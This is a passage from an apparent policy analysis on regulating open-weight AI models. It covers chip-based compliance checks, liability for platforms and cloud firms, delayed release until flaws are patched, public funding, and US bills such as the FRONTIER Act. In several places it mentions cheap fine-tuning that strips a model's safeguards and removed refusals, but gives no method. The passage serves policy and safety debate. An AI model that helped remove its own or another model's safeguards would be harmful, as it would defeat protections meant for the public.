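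His preferred approach is to let developers publish weights and to build verification into the chips. One proposed design, FlexHEG, puts an AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor could confirm that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing the model. Gomes would start with three rules:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
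2. The most capable models run only as registered copies on approved hardware.
3. Chips regularly prove that they comply, and lose some of their abilities if they miss a check.

The first rule would record only large training runs, so it would miss the small amounts of fine-tuning that remove safeguards, which Gomes criticises the EU for overlooking. The second rule seems incompatible with open weights, because a developer cannot publish a model for anyone to copy and also limit it to registered copies. Gomes would apply this rule to models trained with about as much compute as today's frontier models, so it might not cover K3.1 Pro.

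Chip rules would bind far fewer companies than rules for developers. Gomes points out that Nvidia designs most frontier chips and TSMC makes them, so a rule for those two would cover much of the market. But if Chinese manufacturers did not cooperate, developers in China could use chips without the mechanism.

Older chips without the mechanism are another gap. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips included the mechanism, the older chips' share would fall to half after one year and an eighth after three. But an attacker does not need a large share. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, on a small model, took 17 hours on two graphics processors.

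Legitimate users would also lose some independence. A hospital that ran a model on its own computers to avoid a foreign shutdown would still depend on whoever controlled the checks in its chips. Gomes proposes regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur, so that richer countries would not control the process alone. Engineers have built prototypes of some of the functions needed, but current secure hardware is poorly suited to large models because it mostly uses ordinary processors. In one study Gomes cites, graphics processors ran models about 12 times as fast.

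### Duties for websites and cloud companies

Gomes would also use legal liability. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a company that deploys a modified model could have to pay for harm the model causes. Gomes would make platforms liable for hosting models on hardware that does not pass the checks, and computing suppliers liable for failing to investigate suspicious customers. These businesses have money to lose, unlike an anonymous person who republishes a model after removing its refusals. Gomes acknowledges that liability does little about misuse by people who are not running a business.

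Download sites could be required to check modified models and remove those designed to help with attacks. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Guardian, an automated security tool connected to Hugging Face, has already helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models. But Guardian looks for problems such as hidden backdoors, which are much easier to test for than hacking ability.

Testing every model a site hosts would be expensive. Gomes reports that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. AISI's ten runs of GLM-5.2 on one cyber range would cost about $460 at advertised prices. At that price per model, testing two million models would cost $920 million. Most of them are much smaller than GLM-5.2 and pose little danger, so a site could test only the most capable models and their modified versions.

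Cloud companies could verify customers who rent enough processors to run a large model, and investigate reports of abuse. This would affect many more people than a rule for download sites, because few people can afford their own hardware. Closer monitoring would protect better against abuse but also expose data that many customers choose open-weight models to keep private.

If a country refused to impose these duties, its websites could keep distributing the weights and its cloud companies could keep running them, so people determined to misuse the model could still get it. No study has measured how many attacks these duties would prevent.

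### Delaying publication until defenders make repairs

A developer could wait to publish a model's weights until defenders have repaired enough of the flaws the model can find. The condition would have to cover a limited set of serious flaws in important software. In May 2026, 455 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no patch. Maintainers were producing roughly 100 patches a month, so fixing these flaws would have taken about four and a half months even if every patch had gone to them, and more reports were arriving.

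Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by only two weeks, in which maintainers would repair about 50 flaws at a rate of 100 patches a month. A longer delay helps only if maintainers use the time to repair flaws and no other developer publishes a similar model. In Moonshot's own hacking test, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored higher than the published K3.1 Pro, so delaying K3.1 Pro alone might have protected few systems.

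Checking the condition would also be difficult, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic could not safely send its list to a rival developer. A testing body such as AISI could instead run the unpublished model against the flaws and tell the developer only whether it may publish. The developer would then have to wait for volunteers to repair the flaws, unless it paid for the repairs. Legitimate users would get the model months late but could eventually run it privately, which a permanent restriction would not allow.

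### Public funding for safer open models

Governments could pay developers to publish safer models, as Hedlin proposes for the United States. In the open letter supporting open weights, companies also ask for public investment in more computing power for startups and researchers, and in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, according to PPC Land.

Funders could pay for filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, which is the safeguard with the best experimental support. *Beyond the Binary* also recommends funding research on tamper-resistant weights and on encryption that would let only authorised users modify a model. Much of this work is at an early stage, so a subsidy that required finished safeguards might attract few applicants.

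Only developers that want the funding would have to comply. Legitimate users would lose only the abilities that a developer removed, and taxpayers would bear the cost. But releasing a safer model does not remove a more dangerous one from the internet. Ordinary businesses might switch from models with weak safeguards if the funded models were as good and as cheap, while criminals could keep using the old ones.

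### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It was before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Anthropic circulated a different draft in Congress, based on a framework it released in June. Politico published that draft in October.

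The table combines the terms of the FRONTIER Act, taken from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), with those of the June framework, taken from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The last row describes Anthropic's draft bill.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Companies covered | All developers of such models; more duties for those with high spending and revenue | AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion spent on AI research and development |
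| Outside evaluation | Yearly audits for large developers; licensed evaluators for the largest | Independent evaluators |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to open-weight developers because its definition of deployment, which is similar to the one in California's SB 53, includes publishing a model's weights. The bill also lists the release of weights as a possible "substantial modification", so a company that sold hosted access to a frontier model and later published the weights could have to report on the model's risks again.

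The bill would probably still not cover K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot seems to have trained it with much less than 10²⁶ operations. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to make equally dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

The test for large developers would cover more open-weight companies than California's does. A company would need only $50 million in revenue over three years and $1 billion in spending on AI development. A well-funded developer that gave its models away could qualify while earning far less than the $500 million a year that California's test requires.

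The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods. If officials learned of the danger in time, they could use this power to stop an American company from publishing weights. After publication, an order would bind the developer but not the people with copies. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, but the fines would be difficult to collect from a company with no American assets.

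Anthropic's framework has a lower compute threshold and might cover K3.1 Pro, depending on Moonshot's finances and the exact amount of compute used in training. The framework's summary does not exempt open-weight models. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports that Dario Amodei opposed banning open-weight models but considered them potentially riskier than closed ones because developers cannot withdraw them.

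The power to block a model would be hard to use under the draft bill. Officials would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of allowing it. Evaluators could also certify themselves, so developers might choose the least demanding ones.

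Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency but that this power needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wants the government to withdraw a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. Cimino had compared the draft to the handling of urgent workplace dangers, but Mowshowitz points out that even there, officials can get a temporary court order without giving notice. Speed matters most for open weights, because a ruling comes too late once they are published, whereas a week's delay over a hosted model allows a week of misuse.

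A federal bill from 2025 was stricter than either proposal. Biometric Update reports that it would prohibit developers from deploying a covered model, including by open-source release, unless they complied with a federal testing programme. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. The bill could stop an American company from making a dangerous release, but it would do little about weights from a foreign developer that ignored the law.

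### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

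The limits could apply to both hosted and open-weight models, but only if their developers signed the agreement. Outsiders could check an open-weight model more easily, because anyone with the weights can measure its perplexity. With a hosted model, they would need the developer to share the probability the model gives each token.

Perplexity would be a poor measure of K3.1 Pro's danger. Moonshot found that the model became better at hacking with more post-training, which does not necessarily make a model better at predicting ordinary text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic similarly objected on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to manipulate, and would encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning instead.

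If the companies with the best hosted models were the only ones to stop at a limit, open-weight developers could catch up. Open-weight models are currently about five months behind, so a pause of that length could remove the lead. The pause might also slow developers that train on the answers of hosted models, since they would have no stronger model to copy. The public would have to wait for more capable models, and the signatories could lose customers to companies that had not signed.

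Chinese developers' participation would therefore matter more than that of most other companies. Altman had earlier called for an American-led system of shared standards and suggested, as one option, starting with the G7, which does not include China. Fortune (2026) reported that China's role was unclear. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests using trade to get China to agree to a slower pace. To cover open-weight models, such a deal would have to limit what developers may publish as well as what they may train.
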